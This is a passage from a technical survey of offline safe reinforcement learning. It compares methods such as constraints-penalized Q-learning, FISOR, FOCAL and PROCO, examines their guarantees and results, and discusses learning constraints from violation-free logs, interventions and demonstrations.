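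Huang and colleagues support this with a short proof. If the added demonstrations resemble the states of filtered operation more closely than the original ones do, mixing them in brings the whole dataset closer to those states. This condition is hard to verify because nobody knows the states of filtered operation before the policy exists. Varying the paths is a reasonable guess for a filter that pushes an arm sideways around objects. For the car, whose safety function only slows it down, the equivalent would be to log approaches to the wall at many speeds.

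## Training a policy offline under safety constraints

With a safety function, an offline learner can check any action in any state, so it only has to find the best of the permitted actions. Recent research has concentrated on the case without one, where the learner has to infer from the logged costs which actions are dangerous.

### A limit on expected cost

Let $V_r^\pi(s)$ be the expected discounted reward of policy $\pi$ from state $s$, and $V_c^\pi(s)$ the expected discounted cost. Most methods that learn from logged costs try to solve

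$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_s[V_r^\pi(s)] \quad \text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_s[V_c^\pi(s)] \le \kappa, \quad D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta)\le\epsilon,$$

where $\kappa$ is the cost limit, $\pi_\beta$ the behaviour policy, and $D$ a measure of how far the two policies differ. The last constraint keeps the new policy near actions whose results the log contains. The usual way to handle the cost limit is to put a price $\lambda$ on cost, maximize $V_r^\pi - \lambda(V_c^\pi - \kappa)$, and raise the price for as long as the cost is too high.

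Because the limit applies to an average, a policy with no cost on nine trips and a cost of 50 on the tenth meets a limit of 5 per trip. The objective also doesn't reward keeping the cost further below the limit, so when riskier behavior earns more reward, the best policy incurs as much cost as the limit allows. In *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated rolling ball under several limits. When they raised the limit from 5 to 40, the average cost rose from 0 to about 28 and the reward doubled.

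A cost limit of zero would rule out violations in principle, but Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* that it fails in practice. Cost is never negative, so the estimate of $V_c$ would have to be exactly zero, which a neural network almost never outputs.

### Constraints-penalized Q-learning

Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021), in *Constraints Penalized Q-Learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, explain why the obvious approach works badly. That approach combines a second value function for cost, as in safe reinforcement learning, with a penalty for leaving the data, as in offline learning. Suppose half of the log comes from careful drivers and half from reckless ones. A policy that stays close to the whole log has to copy some of the reckless driving, and may then break the cost limit. Deleting the reckless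 trips would also remove the stretches where those drivers were fast and safe. A good policy would combine a reckless driver's fast start with a careful driver's braking.

Constraints-penalized Q-learning therefore drops the explicit requirement to stay close to the behaviour policy, and treats out-of-distribution actions as unsafe instead. It first trains a conditional variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each logged action into a short code and reconstructs the action from it. An action with an unusual code counts as out-of-distribution, and training pushes its estimated cost $Q_c$ above the limit. The reward update then ignores the value of every action whose estimated cost is too high:

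$$Q_r(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\big[\mathbf{1}\{Q_c(s',a')\le\kappa\}\,Q_r(s',a')\big].$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Finally, the policy maximizes the reward values after the same masking.

Multiplying by zero is a penalty only if rewards are positive, as Xu et al. assume. The car in the earlier examples gets −1 per second, so zero is the highest value it can have, and the mask would give crashing the same value as arriving instantly. Anyone who applies the method to such a task has to make the rewards positive first by adding a constant.

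Another weakness is that the mask compares future cost with the full limit at every step. With a limit of 5, a policy that has already accumulated a cost of 4 may still choose an action with an expected future cost of 5.

The method did poorly in later tests. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, ran it on tasks from DSRL, a standard collection of simulated tasks with logged data. On nine driving tasks, it stayed within the cost limit but earned slightly less reward than the worst trip in the data. On one task with a simulated car and buttons, its cost was 40 times the limit.

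### The feasibility value

Zheng and colleagues replace the expected sum of costs with the worst single violation. Let $h(s)$ be positive if state $s$ violates the constraint and zero or negative otherwise. For the car, $h$ can be minus the distance to the wall. The feasibility value is the worst future violation under the best possible policy:

$$V_h^*(s) = \min_\pi \max_{t\ge 0} h(s_t), \qquad s_0 = s.$$

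$Q_h^*(s,a)$ is the same quantity when the first action is fixed. A state is feasible if $V_h^*(s)\le 0$.

From 10 metres at 3 metres per second, the car can stop 5.5 metres from the wall, so $V_h^*=-5.5$. If it coasts for the first second, it can still stop 2.5 metres short, so $Q_h^*=-2.5$. After a second of full throttle, even full braking would take it 1.5 metres into the wall, so $Q_h^*=1.5$. The infeasible state at 4.2 metres has $V_h^*=0.3$, although its logged cost is 0. If $Q_h^*$ were known exactly, the rule "accept $a$ if $Q_h^*(s,a)\le 0$" would be a perfect safety function. A learner has only an estimate of $Q_h^*$, so the actions it accepts are not verified safe.

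The worst violation from now on is either the present one or the worst later one, whichever is larger. This gives an update that works on logged transitions:

$$Q_h(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma\max\big\{h(s),\ \min_{a'}Q_h(s',a')\big\}.$$

The discount $\gamma$ makes repeated updates converge, and the result approaches the true feasibility value as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

Most logs contain only costs, not distances. Keswani and colleagues, following Zheng and colleagues, set $h=-1$ if the cost is zero and $h=25$ if it is positive. The large value probably offsets the discount. In a state where a violation is unavoidable but $k$ steps away, the update converges to $-1+26\gamma^k$. With $\gamma=0.99$, this is positive for $k$ up to 324. If $h$ were 1 instead of 25 for violations, it would be positive only for $k$ up to 68, and the learner would classify earlier states as feasible.

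The minimum over $a'$ causes the same problem as the maximum in ordinary Q-learning, because it selects unfamiliar actions whose danger the network underestimates. Zheng and colleagues avoid this by estimating $V_h$ from logged actions only. They use expectile regression, which weights squared errors by $\tau$, between 0.5 and 1, when the logged action is less dangerous than the current estimate, and by $1-\tau$ when it is more dangerous. This pulls the estimate towards the values of the safest logged actions.

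The estimate depends on $\tau$ and on how common the safe actions are. Suppose half of the logged actions in a state have $Q_h=-1$ and half have $Q_h=25$. The state is feasible, since half of the drivers got through it safely. With $\tau=0.9$ the estimate is 1.6, which wrongly marks the state as infeasible, and with $\tau=0.99$ it is −0.74, which correctly marks the state as feasible.

Randomness in the environment can make $Q_h$ underestimate danger. The feasibility value is defined by the worst case, but the squared error used to fit $Q_h$ averages over the next states in the log, so the network learns something closer to an average. An action that leads straight to a crash one time in fifty gets a value of about $0.98\times(-1)+0.02\times 25=-0.48$ and counts as safe.

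FISOR, the method that Zheng and colleagues build on these estimates, trains the policy differently in the two kinds of state. In feasible states it maximizes reward using only actions with $Q_h\le 0$. In infeasible states reward no longer matters, and it minimizes the violation. The best policy under these rules has the form

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)\ \propto\ \pi_\beta(a\mid s)\,w(s,a),$$

so it imitates the behaviour policy with some actions weighted up and others down. A diffusion model, which generates actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers, learns this weighted distribution. The two value functions and the policy no longer have to adapt to one another during training, which had made earlier methods unstable.

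Zheng and colleagues report that FISOR was the only method in their comparison to meet the safety criterion on every task. But the criterion limits only the average cost per episode. In the tests by Keswani and colleagues, the limit was 10 on some tasks and 5 on the others. FISOR passed one of the tasks with an average of 8.3, although it aims for no violations at all.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

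FOCAL, the method of Keswani and colleagues, keeps FISOR's feasibility values but changes how the policy learns from them. Methods like FISOR usually weight each logged action by $\exp(A/T)$, where $A$ is the action's estimated advantage over the average and $T$ is a temperature. If the estimate is too high by $3T$, the weight is about 20 times too large. FOCAL instead shifts each logged action slightly in the direction that improves its value, which means more reward in feasible states and less danger in infeasible ones. A penalty discourages large shifts.

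When the trained policy runs, it generates several candidate actions, discards those with an estimated $Q_h$ above zero, and executes the remaining one with the highest reward value. If no candidate passes, it executes the least dangerous one. This works like a safety function with a learned check. Keswani and colleagues say it reduces violations but does not eliminate them.

The table gives average reward and cost from their comparison on 26 tasks. Reward is scaled so that the worst episode in the data has a reward of 0 and the best has a reward of 1. A cost of 1 is at the limit.

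| Method | 9 robot tasks (Safety-Gymnasium) | 8 robot tasks (Bullet) | 9 driving tasks (MetaDrive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints-penalized Q-learning | 0.05 / 11.51 | 0.32 / 5.28 | −0.06 / 0.24 |
| Koirala and colleagues | 0.49 / 1.29 | 0.43 / 0.32 | 0.59 / 1.22 |
| FISOR | 0.33 / 0.39 | 0.39 / 0.10 | 0.36 / 0.25 |
| FOCAL | 0.47 / 0.39 | 0.54 / 0.17 | 0.35 / 0.70 |

Only FISOR and FOCAL stayed within the limit on every task. The method of Koirala and colleagues, which first learns a conservatively safe policy with an autoencoder, earned more reward on the driving tasks but exceeded the limit on them. FOCAL is also faster than FISOR, taking 1.43 seconds to run a thousand steps of a simulated walking task, while FISOR took about 18. This speed matters if the policy has to share a short control cycle with a safety function.

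*Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) returns to a limit on total cost, but tracks how much of it is left. The method first ignores reward and learns $Q_C^*(s,a)$, the lowest expected future cost after each action. When the remaining budget is $\delta$, the policy may take only actions with $Q_C^*(s,a)\le\delta$. The policy receives the budget as part of the state, and training pairs each logged transition with random budgets large enough to allow it. If the limit is 5 and the cost so far is 4, the policy can therefore choose only actions with $Q_C^*(s,a)\le 1$. This solves the problem noted above for constraints-penalized Q-learning.

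Simple subtraction breaks down when outcomes are random. Suppose the budget is 4 and an action leads with equal probability to a state where the lowest future cost is 0 or to one where it is 6. The expected cost is 3, so the action is allowed, but in the bad case no action fits the remaining budget. Brahmanage and Kumar therefore set the next budget to

$$\delta' = V_C^*(s') + \frac{\delta - Q_C^*(s,a)}{\gamma},$$

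where $V_C^*(s')$ is the lowest expected cost from the next state. Leaving out discounting, the new budget is 1 after the good outcome and 7 after the bad one. The average is still 4, so they can prove that the policy respects the limit on expected cost. But bad luck increases the allowance, which is acceptable for fuel or wear and hard to defend for collisions.

Across 38 tasks, the average cost of this method was 0.57 to 0.81 times the limit, depending on the type of task. On the driving tasks it earned a reward of 0.69, while the method of Koirala and colleagues earned 0.74 but had a cost of 1.24 times the limit. In a test on ship navigation in the Singapore Strait, the policy learned from recorded traffic and completed 88% of its voyages. Its rate of close encounters was 0.26, compared with 0.30 for the recorded ships. The method of Koirala and colleagues had a lower rate, 0.17, but completed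 only 23% of its voyages.

Chemingui and colleagues address how to choose $\lambda$. Adjusting it normally requires repeatedly estimating the current policy's cost from the log, which is unreliable. Their method uses a few fixed values of $\lambda$, five in the main experiments, and a bandit algorithm that learns how often to pick each one. After each pick, an ordinary offline algorithm trains for ten steps on the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost. With a cost limit of 5, their method was the only one of nine to stay within the limit on all eight Bullet tasks.

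One of those eight results, on a drone task, is weaker than it looks. The mean cost over three training runs was 0.68 of the limit, but the standard deviation was 1.18. Because costs cannot be negative, three runs can produce those figures only if two had no cost and the third had about twice the limit. An engineer who trained only once could have ended up with the policy that exceeded the limit.

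The same paper found that FISOR exceeded the limit on two tasks, with costs of 1.28 and 2.52. Keswani and colleagues measured 0.00 and 0.55 on those tasks with the same limit. The results for constraints-penalized Q-learning differ more. On a task where a car drives in a circle, one paper reports a cost of zero and the other reports 4.48 times the limit. Both used three training runs and twenty test episodes per run, so another evaluation could easily contradict a claim that a method is "safe on all tasks".

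### Training with a given safety function

When a safety function $\varphi$ is available, the learner can remove unverified actions from the problem, keeping the states, rewards and transitions but allowing only the actions in $\mathcal{A}_\varphi(s)$ in each state $s$. By the induction argument for safety functions, this smaller problem never runs out of actions, so it is still a Markov decision process. Its optimal values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation with the maximum taken only over $\mathcal{A}_\varphi(s')$, and the learner can estimate them from logged transitions with the masked update introduced earlier for executed actions. Two maxima over the same set of actions differ by at most the largest difference between the two value functions, so each full round of exact updates multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. With finitely many states and actions and enough data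 on every verified-safe action, the estimates converge to the values of the best policy that uses only verified-safe actions. This method doesn't need the cost, the limit $\kappa$ or the multiplier $\lambda$, because the learner no longer has to trade reward against safety.

Masking during training, unlike filtering only the finished policy, keeps the values of disallowed actions out of the updates for earlier states. Suppose the car is at 10 metres and the network's value estimates are −3 for full throttle, −4 for an acceleration of 0.65 and −5 for coasting. Ordinary Q-learning passes the −3 back to earlier states, although the safety function will never allow full throttle here. The estimated values of those earlier states are then too high, and a policy trained on them may favour actions that lead to those states. The masked update instead passes back −4, the highest value among the allowed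 actions.

That −4 may be an extrapolation, since careful drivers rarely accelerate towards a wall. The mask removes unsafe actions from the maximum but keeps unfamiliar ones that are safe. An error in the value of a verified-safe action can make the car slow or send it the wrong way, but cannot make it crash as long as $\varphi$ is sound and stays in place.

To limit such errors, the learner can take the maximum only over actions that are both verified safe and supported by the data. Let $\mathcal{B}(s)$ be the supported actions in state $s$, for instance those to which a model of the behaviour policy gives at least a minimum probability. The maximum then runs over $\mathcal{A}_\varphi(s')\cap\mathcal{B}(s')$. With continuous actions, the learner can draw candidates from the behaviour model, discard those that fail the safety check, and take the best of the rest, as FOCAL does with its learned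 check.

A log collected behind the same safety function makes the restricted update even easier to implement. If the learner trains on executed actions, all of them have passed the check, except any flagged emergencies. Implicit Q-learning evaluates only logged actions, so it then performs the restricted update without extra code. The trained policy still needs the safety function at run time.

### When no logged action is verified safe

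The two sets may not overlap at all. This rarely happens when the same safety function was used during data collection, because every recorded action was then verified as safe. It becomes likely when engineers add a safety function after the data were collected, or make an existing one stricter.

Suppose the new function keeps the car at least 0.4 metres from the wall. When the car is 4.9 metres from the wall and moving at 3 metres per second, only full braking passes its check. The drivers in the log braked at −0.95 in this state and stopped 16 centimetres from the wall. They avoided a collision, but their action is not verified safe, and the log has no example of full braking in this state.

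One option is to give such a state the lowest possible value, which is −100 for a reward of −1 per second forever and a discount factor of $\gamma=0.99$. The policy will then avoid the state, which is reasonable if there are other routes. But if every route to the goal leads through states like this one, the policy may learn to stay where it is.

The learner could also use the network's extrapolation from −0.95 to −1. Full braking is verified safe, so only its reward is uncertain, and the estimate is probably good over such a small gap. The estimate would be much less reliable if the drivers had all accelerated.

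The safety function itself can often help. If it has a model of the car and a fail-safe controller, the learner can simulate the controller from this state. Full braking stops the car after three seconds at 0.4 metres, which is close enough to count as arrival, so the total reward without discounting is −3, far above −100. A conformant model of a less predictable system would give a range of outcomes, and the learner could use the worst. The learner must know the reward function to do this, and the simulation gives no information about actions better than the fail-safe one.

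Having data for the logged action, −0.95, does not justify using its value, because the car will not be allowed to execute that action. Engineers who think the new margin is too strict should change the safety function and verify it again rather than bypass it during training. They can also collect more data with the function switched on, including examples of full braking from this state.

I would simulate the fail-safe controller where possible and use the pessimistic value elsewhere. The verified set should stay a hard limit, but the requirement that the data support the policy's actions can be relaxed slightly, because violating it lowers reward rather than causing accidents.

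There is little direct evidence for any of these choices on continuous tasks. Brahmanage and Kumar's update comes closest because it restricts value learning to a set of permitted actions, but that set comes from logged costs and may be wrong. In robot experiments, Gadipudi and colleagues applied implicit Q-learning to the actions executed after a given filter was applied, but they did not compare it with an unmasked version of the same algorithm. None of the methods that Keswani, Brahmanage, Chemingui and their co-authors compare takes a given safety function as input. For problems with finitely many states and actions, Galesloot and colleagues combine offline policy improvement with a shield.

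### What the theory guarantees

The mathematical guarantees for constrained offline learning concern expected cost, and most depend on an assumption about coverage. Wei, Peng and colleagues, in *Adversarially Trained Weighted Actor-Critic for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, measure coverage of a policy $\pi$ by

$$C_\pi = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mu}\left[\left(\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}\right)^2\right]},$$

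where $d^\pi(s,a)$ is how often $\pi$ visits a state and action, and $\mu(s,a)$ is how often they occur in the data. If the two match, $C_\pi=1$. In the earlier example with four actions, take a policy that always chooses action 1. Under fail-safe replacement the data contain that action half the time, so $C_\pi^2=2$. Under projection they contain it a tenth of the time, so $C_\pi^2=10$. The main error term in the guarantee grows with $C_\pi/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ samples, so the projected log would have to be five times as large for the same accuracy.

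A policy that takes the unsafe action 4 has infinite $C_\pi$, because the log never contains that action. Some earlier theory assumed that the data covers all policies well, and Wei and colleagues point out that in safety problems this would require data from every dangerous state and action. The common method of adjusting a penalty weight $\lambda$ seems to need that assumption, since it must accurately evaluate every intermediate policy, including the unsafe ones produced when $\lambda$ was too low.

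The weighted safe actor-critic algorithm instead uses a large, fixed penalty that applies only when the new policy looks more dangerous than a chosen reference policy. The data need to cover only that reference policy. With enough data, the new policy earns at least about as much reward as the reference, and its average cost is higher by at most a small error plus $V_{\max}/\lambda$, where $V_{\max}=1/(1-\gamma)$. The behaviour policy always meets the coverage condition because its $C_\pi$ is 1. However, the guarantee limits cost only relative to the reference policy. If the reference is the behaviour policy and the drivers in the log crashed on 2% of trips, a new policy that crashes as often still meets the safety guarantee. The proof also assumes a finite set of actions.

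In *Doubly Pessimistic Algorithms for Strictly Safe Off-Policy Optimization*, Amani and Yang set an absolute limit on a policy's expected cost. Their algorithm uses the data to construct a cautious set of policies that should meet the limit, then chooses among them using cautious estimates of reward. They bound how far the chosen policy falls short of the best safe one. This bound doesn't assume good coverage, but it depends on the data and can be large if coverage is poor. For a more specific bound, they assume that the environment has a linear structure and that the data cover it well. "Strictly safe" in the title refers to expected cost, so individual violations remain possible.

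More recent methods also have guarantees, but these are weaker than they first seem. *LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to minimize cost, then trains the same network further to maximize reward, with a penalty on cost to preserve what it learned in the first phase. The paper's bound on cost applies only to the policy after the first phase. For the final policy, which is the one that would be deployed, the paper bounds only the loss of reward. The cost bound also assumes that the data cover every policy under consideration, and the amount of data it requires grows with the fourth power of the time horizon, so a task twice as long needs sixteen times as much.

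Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, imitate the behaviour policy with a diffusion model and keep the new policy close to it. When the directions of improvement for reward and cost conflict, they remove the conflicting part of each. They prove that a policy close to the behaviour policy cannot cost much more:

$$V_c^{\pi} \le V_c^{\pi_\beta} + \frac{(c_{\max}+\gamma\,\epsilon_{\text{adv}})\sqrt{2\,\epsilon_{\text{dist}}}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

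Here $c_{\max}$ is the largest cost of one step, $\epsilon_{\text{dist}}$ bounds the distance between the policies in every state, and $\epsilon_{\text{adv}}$ reflects how much the behaviour policy's actions differ in cost from the new policy's. With $\gamma=0.99$, $c_{\max}=1$ and $\epsilon_{\text{adv}}=0$, the most favourable value, the bound allows an extra cost of 1,414 at a distance of 0.01, although the total discounted cost cannot exceed 100. To limit the extra cost to 1, the distance would have to be below five billionths, which leaves almost no room to improve on the behaviour policy.

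## Learning from data that contain no violations

Methods that learn a constraint from logged costs need examples of violations. For example, Keswani and colleagues assume a dataset with both safe and unsafe trajectories. A safety function is meant to prevent unsafe trajectories during data collection, so the better it works, the less these methods can learn from the log.

The failure is easy to see in the feasibility value, the worst future violation under the best possible policy. If every logged state has $h=-1$, the update becomes

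$$Q_h \leftarrow -(1-\gamma) + \gamma\max\{-1,\ V_h(s')\},$$

and its solution is $-1$ everywhere. A network that has only ever seen $-1$ as a target will output about $-1$ for full throttle in front of a wall too, so the learned check accepts every action. A limit on expected cost does no better. The estimated cost of every policy is zero, the price $\lambda$ on cost falls to zero, and the learner simply maximizes reward.

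A policy that stays close to violation-free data can still be unsafe. In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) deleted every violation from logs and trained a policy to imitate what remained. Its average cost was still 4.4 times the limit.

### Two kinds of clean log

If the data are collected with a safety function that satisfies the induction condition, the system never enters an infeasible state, so a learner that labels every logged state as feasible is correct. Any mistakes it makes are about states and actions that are not in the log.

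A log can also contain no violations because a person or a device stopped the system late. For example, a vehicle that drives towards a wall at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs $10^2/(2\cdot 5)=10$ metres to stop. If a sensor triggers a separate, stronger emergency brake 6 metres from the wall and logging ends at that moment, the last record has a distance of 6 metres, a speed of 10 metres per second and a cost of 0. With its ordinary brakes alone, the vehicle would have hit the wall about 0.7 seconds later at 6.3 metres per second.

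At ten records per second, the records at 9, 8, 7 and 6 metres are all infeasible but have a cost of 0. A learner that relies on these costs will treat driving at full speed to within 6 metres of the wall as harmless. The emergency stop doesn't show that a state was infeasible, because the sensor also stops vehicles travelling below about 7.7 metres per second, which could still have stopped in 6 metres with their ordinary brakes.

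### How PROCO creates the missing examples

Xue and colleagues designed their method, PROCO, for this second kind of log. It adds knowledge from a written description of the constraint and then simulates the violations that the log lacks.

The method first trains seven neural networks on the safe data to predict the next state, and keeps the five with the lowest error on held-out records. A language model then writes a cost function, a short program that marks a state as safe or unsafe. The model's prompt contains the meaning of each observed variable, the constraint in plain English, and an instruction to be a little more cautious than the constraint requires.

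PROCO tests this program on the safe data and on up to 100 known unsafe transitions, which are used only for this test. The program must flag every unsafe transition and should flag between 10% and 30% of the safe data. If it fails, the language model receives the result and tries again, up to ten times. In one task, a robot must stay more than 0.3 metres from hazards. The first program set the threshold at exactly 0.3 metres and flagged 2% of the safe data. The second used 0.6 metres and flagged 40%, and the third and final program used 0.45 metres. In a walking task with a speed limit, the first program missed two of the 100 unsafe transitions even with a 5% margin, because the robot's observations contain only its speed at the end of each step.

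PROCO relabels the log with the accepted program. It also starts simulations from logged states, using the current policy's actions with some random noise, and keeps only the simulations that contain a violation. For these it uses a cautious form of the feasibility update,

$$Q_h(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\gamma)h(s) + \gamma\max\Big\{h(s),\ \max_{i}\min_{a'} Q_h(s'_i,a')\Big\},$$

where $s'_i$ is the next state that network $i$ predicts. The outer maximum picks the most dangerous of the five predictions. The simulated data affect only the safety values, while the reward values and the policy itself train on the original log.

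In the main experiments each simulation lasts a single step, so the cost function has to flag states before the vehicle reaches the wall. One step of full braking takes the vehicle from 6 metres to 5.03 metres from the wall. A cost function that flags only contact with the wall would not flag this state, but one that flags everything within 5.5 metres would. The update then propagates the danger back to the earlier records at 7, 8 and 9 metres. However, the same margin also flags a vehicle moving at 1 metre per second 5 metres from the wall, although it needs only 10 centimetres to stop.

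The margin can also extend too far back. At 12 metres the vehicle can still stop, but PROCO can learn this only if a driver in the log braked there, because it discards simulations that end safely. If every driver in the log coasted at 12 metres, it will probably mark that state as infeasible.

### What the theorems assume

PROCO's first guarantee is that every action in an infeasible state gets a positive $Q_h$, which correctly marks the state as unsafe. This holds if $\gamma$ is close enough to 1 and two assumptions are met. First, from every infeasible state, any sequence of actions must lead to a violation within some fixed number of steps, $H^*$. Second, the true dynamics must always be among the predictions of the five networks. The second assumption is a form of conformance, and Xue and colleagues acknowledge that learned models rarely satisfy it.

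They therefore prove a weaker result for an imperfect model. If $\delta$ bounds the model's error per step and $K$ limits how strongly expected violations depend on the distribution of states, then

$$Q_h(s,a) \ge (1-\gamma^{t})h_{\min} + \gamma^{t}\,\mathbb{E}[h(s_t)] - \gamma^{t}\,t K\delta,$$

where $t$ is the step at which the expected violation is largest. With the labels $-1$ and $25$ used earlier, $K$ is at most 26. If a violation is certain at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is close to 1, the right-hand side is about $25-26\,t\delta$, which is positive only while $t\delta$ is below 0.96. An error of 0.1 per step allows nine steps of warning, and an error of 0.3 allows three.

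These figures use the total variation distance for $\delta$, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The paper instead defines $\delta$ as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, but the bound does not follow from that definition. Two normal distributions with a divergence of 0.01 can have a total variation distance of 0.056, so the paper's version understates the effect of model error.

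A third theorem, which makes no assumption about model error, states that adding PROCO to another method never makes a logged state look safer unless the state still counts as infeasible. On data without violations, this holds trivially because the original method already gives every state the lowest (safest) possible value.

### Results, and what happens when the model is wrong

Xue and colleagues tested PROCO on 17 simulated tasks, twelve in which a robot moves among obstacles and five in which a walking or swimming robot must stay within a speed limit. They added it to three existing methods: FISOR, CAPS and the method of Koirala and colleagues. CAPS chooses among several candidate actions to meet a cost limit. A cost of 1 corresponds to the limit of ten violating steps per episode.

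| Method | Reward / cost without PROCO | Tasks within limit | Reward / cost with PROCO | Tasks within limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0.50 / 10.70 | 0 of 17 | 0.14 / 0.60 | 15 of 17 |
| CAPS | 0.38 / 4.96 | 1 of 17 | 0.11 / 0.69 | 12 of 17 |
| Koirala and colleagues | 0.38 / 6.99 | 2 of 17 | 0.19 / 1.44 | 8 of 17 |

FISOR's cost fell by 94%. The paper reports this as an improvement of 1,011%, which is the difference between the two costs multiplied by 100. But the reward also fell by almost three quarters. On the four tasks where the robot has to press buttons, the reward was between −0.03 and 0.08, so the robot hardly did the task. A robot that stands still would also have a low cost on many of these tasks, but the comparison doesn't include one.

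Relabelling the log with the cautious cost function, without any simulation, reduced FISOR's cost from 10.70 to 1.27. Simulation without relabelling reduced it to 1.01, and the two together reduced it to 0.60. Without the instruction to be cautious the cost was 1.51, and without the checks it was 1.45, so a carelessly written cost function can more than double the cost. Xue and colleagues note that a person could write the function instead. In either case, it can use only variables that the robot observes, and the method doesn't yet work from camera images.

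The average cost rose to 4.41 when Xue and colleagues extended the simulations from one step to five, even though longer simulations should find more distant dangers. Only the obstacle tasks, where the dynamics are harder to learn, got worse. One of them reached a cost of 13.28, while all five speed-limit tasks stayed within the limit.

A model that predicts collisions that would not happen makes the policy avoid safe states and lose reward, while one that misses collisions that would happen makes the learner treat infeasible states as feasible. Suppose the logged drivers only ever braked gently, and the networks extrapolate that full braking gives 8 metres per second squared instead of 5. They would then predict that a car travelling at 10 metres per second can stop within 6.25 metres, so a state 7 metres from an obstacle would look feasible, even though the car actually needs 10 metres.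 Taking the worst of five networks' predictions helps only if their predictions differ, and networks trained on the same log may all make the same error. Held-out records cannot reveal this error because they come from the same gentle drivers.

Xue and colleagues compared PROCO's safety values with those of a FISOR model trained on plenty of unsafe data. There were almost no states that PROCO classified as safe and the FISOR model classified as unsafe. This is encouraging, although the FISOR model's values are also learned estimates.

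The datasets also limit how far the results apply to safety functions. Deleting violations from an ordinary log leaves the infeasible states just before them, so the result resembles a log from a safety function that stops the system too late. A log collected behind a sound safety function has no such states, so the simulations would have to start further from danger, which the paper did not test.

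### Using interventions as labels

A log that records both the proposed and the executed action contains negative examples even if no violation occurred. When the safety function blocks full throttle at 10 metres, the log holds the state and the action that failed the check. A learner can train a classifier on these accepted and rejected proposals. This requires a behaviour policy that proposes unsafe actions fairly often, so data from an impatient driver is more useful than data from a careful one. Some of the rejected actions may have been safe, though.

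Most of the evidence on learning from interventions comes from studies with human supervisors. In *LaND*, Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020) had a small robot drive along 17.4 kilometres of real sidewalk while a person followed with a remote control and took over 1,926 times, about once every nine metres. A network learned to predict from the camera image and the planned steering whether a takeover would follow, and the robot then chose the steering with the lowest predicted chance of one. It outperformed both imitation learning and an earlier reinforcement learning method. The log still contained violations, because the supervisor sometimes took over only after the robot had hit something or entered the street.

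Robots learn less from late takeovers. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) compared equally large datasets with short and long takeover delays on a simulated humanoid. With long delays, the trained robot's runs ended early about three times as often. A demonstration that starts just before a crash shows how to avoid the crash, but may not show how to avoid the situation that led to it.

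Marking everything in a fixed window before the takeover as bad can mislabel some driving. A window of 0.4 seconds would cover exactly the infeasible stretch for the vehicle stopped at 6 metres, but it would be wrong for a slower vehicle that the sensor stopped while it could still brake. Zhu and colleagues ask the supervisor to rate each delay from 1, for a minor mistake, to 4, for a crash. A stretch of driving that provoked a takeover must have been worse than one that did not, provided the supervisor was at least as tolerant in the first case. They learn a cost for each action from many such comparisons.

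On a simulated highway with human supervisors, this method failed in 34% of runs, either by crashing or by leaving the road, compared with 85% for plain imitation of the corrections. With rougher delay ratings, the failure rate rose to 58%. Training used more than 2,200 interventions, along with unsupervised runs that were allowed to crash. Without those unsupervised runs, the failure rate was 50%. The learning was not purely offline, because supervisors also corrected successive versions of the policy.

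Learning from takeovers generally requires an accurate model of when and how people intervene, as *Q-OIL* (2026) points out. People can also label a log afterwards. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) replaces logged costs with human judgements of whether each piece of behaviour was safe. If everything in the log was safe, though, all the labels would be the same.

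### Relabelling with the safety function

If the safety function can run on logged states, it can correct the labels directly. In the late-stop log, it verifies no action as safe at 9, 8, 7 or 6 metres, so the learner can treat those states as infeasible. This requires neither a learned dynamics model nor a guess about the supervisor's delay.

If the same safety function was active during data collection, every executed action passed it, so relabelling those actions adds no information. The engineer has to query the function on unexecuted actions, for instance ten random accelerations in each logged state. The engineer can also add artificial states closer to danger, as Gadipudi and colleagues did with their simulated near-collisions.

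A network trained on such labels only approximates the safety function, so it can be wrong where the function was right. It is useful for steering the policy away from actions the function would reject, but it is a poor substitute for the function.

### Inferring the constraint from demonstrations

A person's safe behaviour can reveal a constraint if they had a reason to break it. If a driver takes a detour when the direct route would be faster, something probably blocks the direct route. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) used this idea to infer unsafe regions from safe demonstrations and computer-generated unsafe ones.

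In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) infer constraints from an expert's safe demonstrations without knowing the system's dynamics. They learn a dynamics model from the demonstrations, make small random changes to the expert's actions, and simulate the results. When an altered route would earn more reward than the expert's, they train a network to mark it as violating the constraint. They reason that an optimal expert would have taken the better route if it were allowed.

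In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the inferred and the true unsafe regions averaged 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match. ICSDICE, an earlier offline method that also needs data that may contain violations, reached 0.43. On five simulated robots, policies trained with the inferred constraints had 35% to 97% fewer violations than policies trained with ICSDICE. The policies with fewer violations were still far from safe. A four-legged robot that had to avoid a blocked area was in violation for about 15 of every 1,000 steps.

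The method needs a known reward and experts who are close to optimal. If a driver habitually stops 3 metres from a wall, the method would treat the wall as 3 metres thicker than it is. Data collected with a safety function active have a related problem, because the executed actions depend on what the function allows. At best, the method would recover the function's limits, and would therefore also rule out any safe actions that the function blocks.

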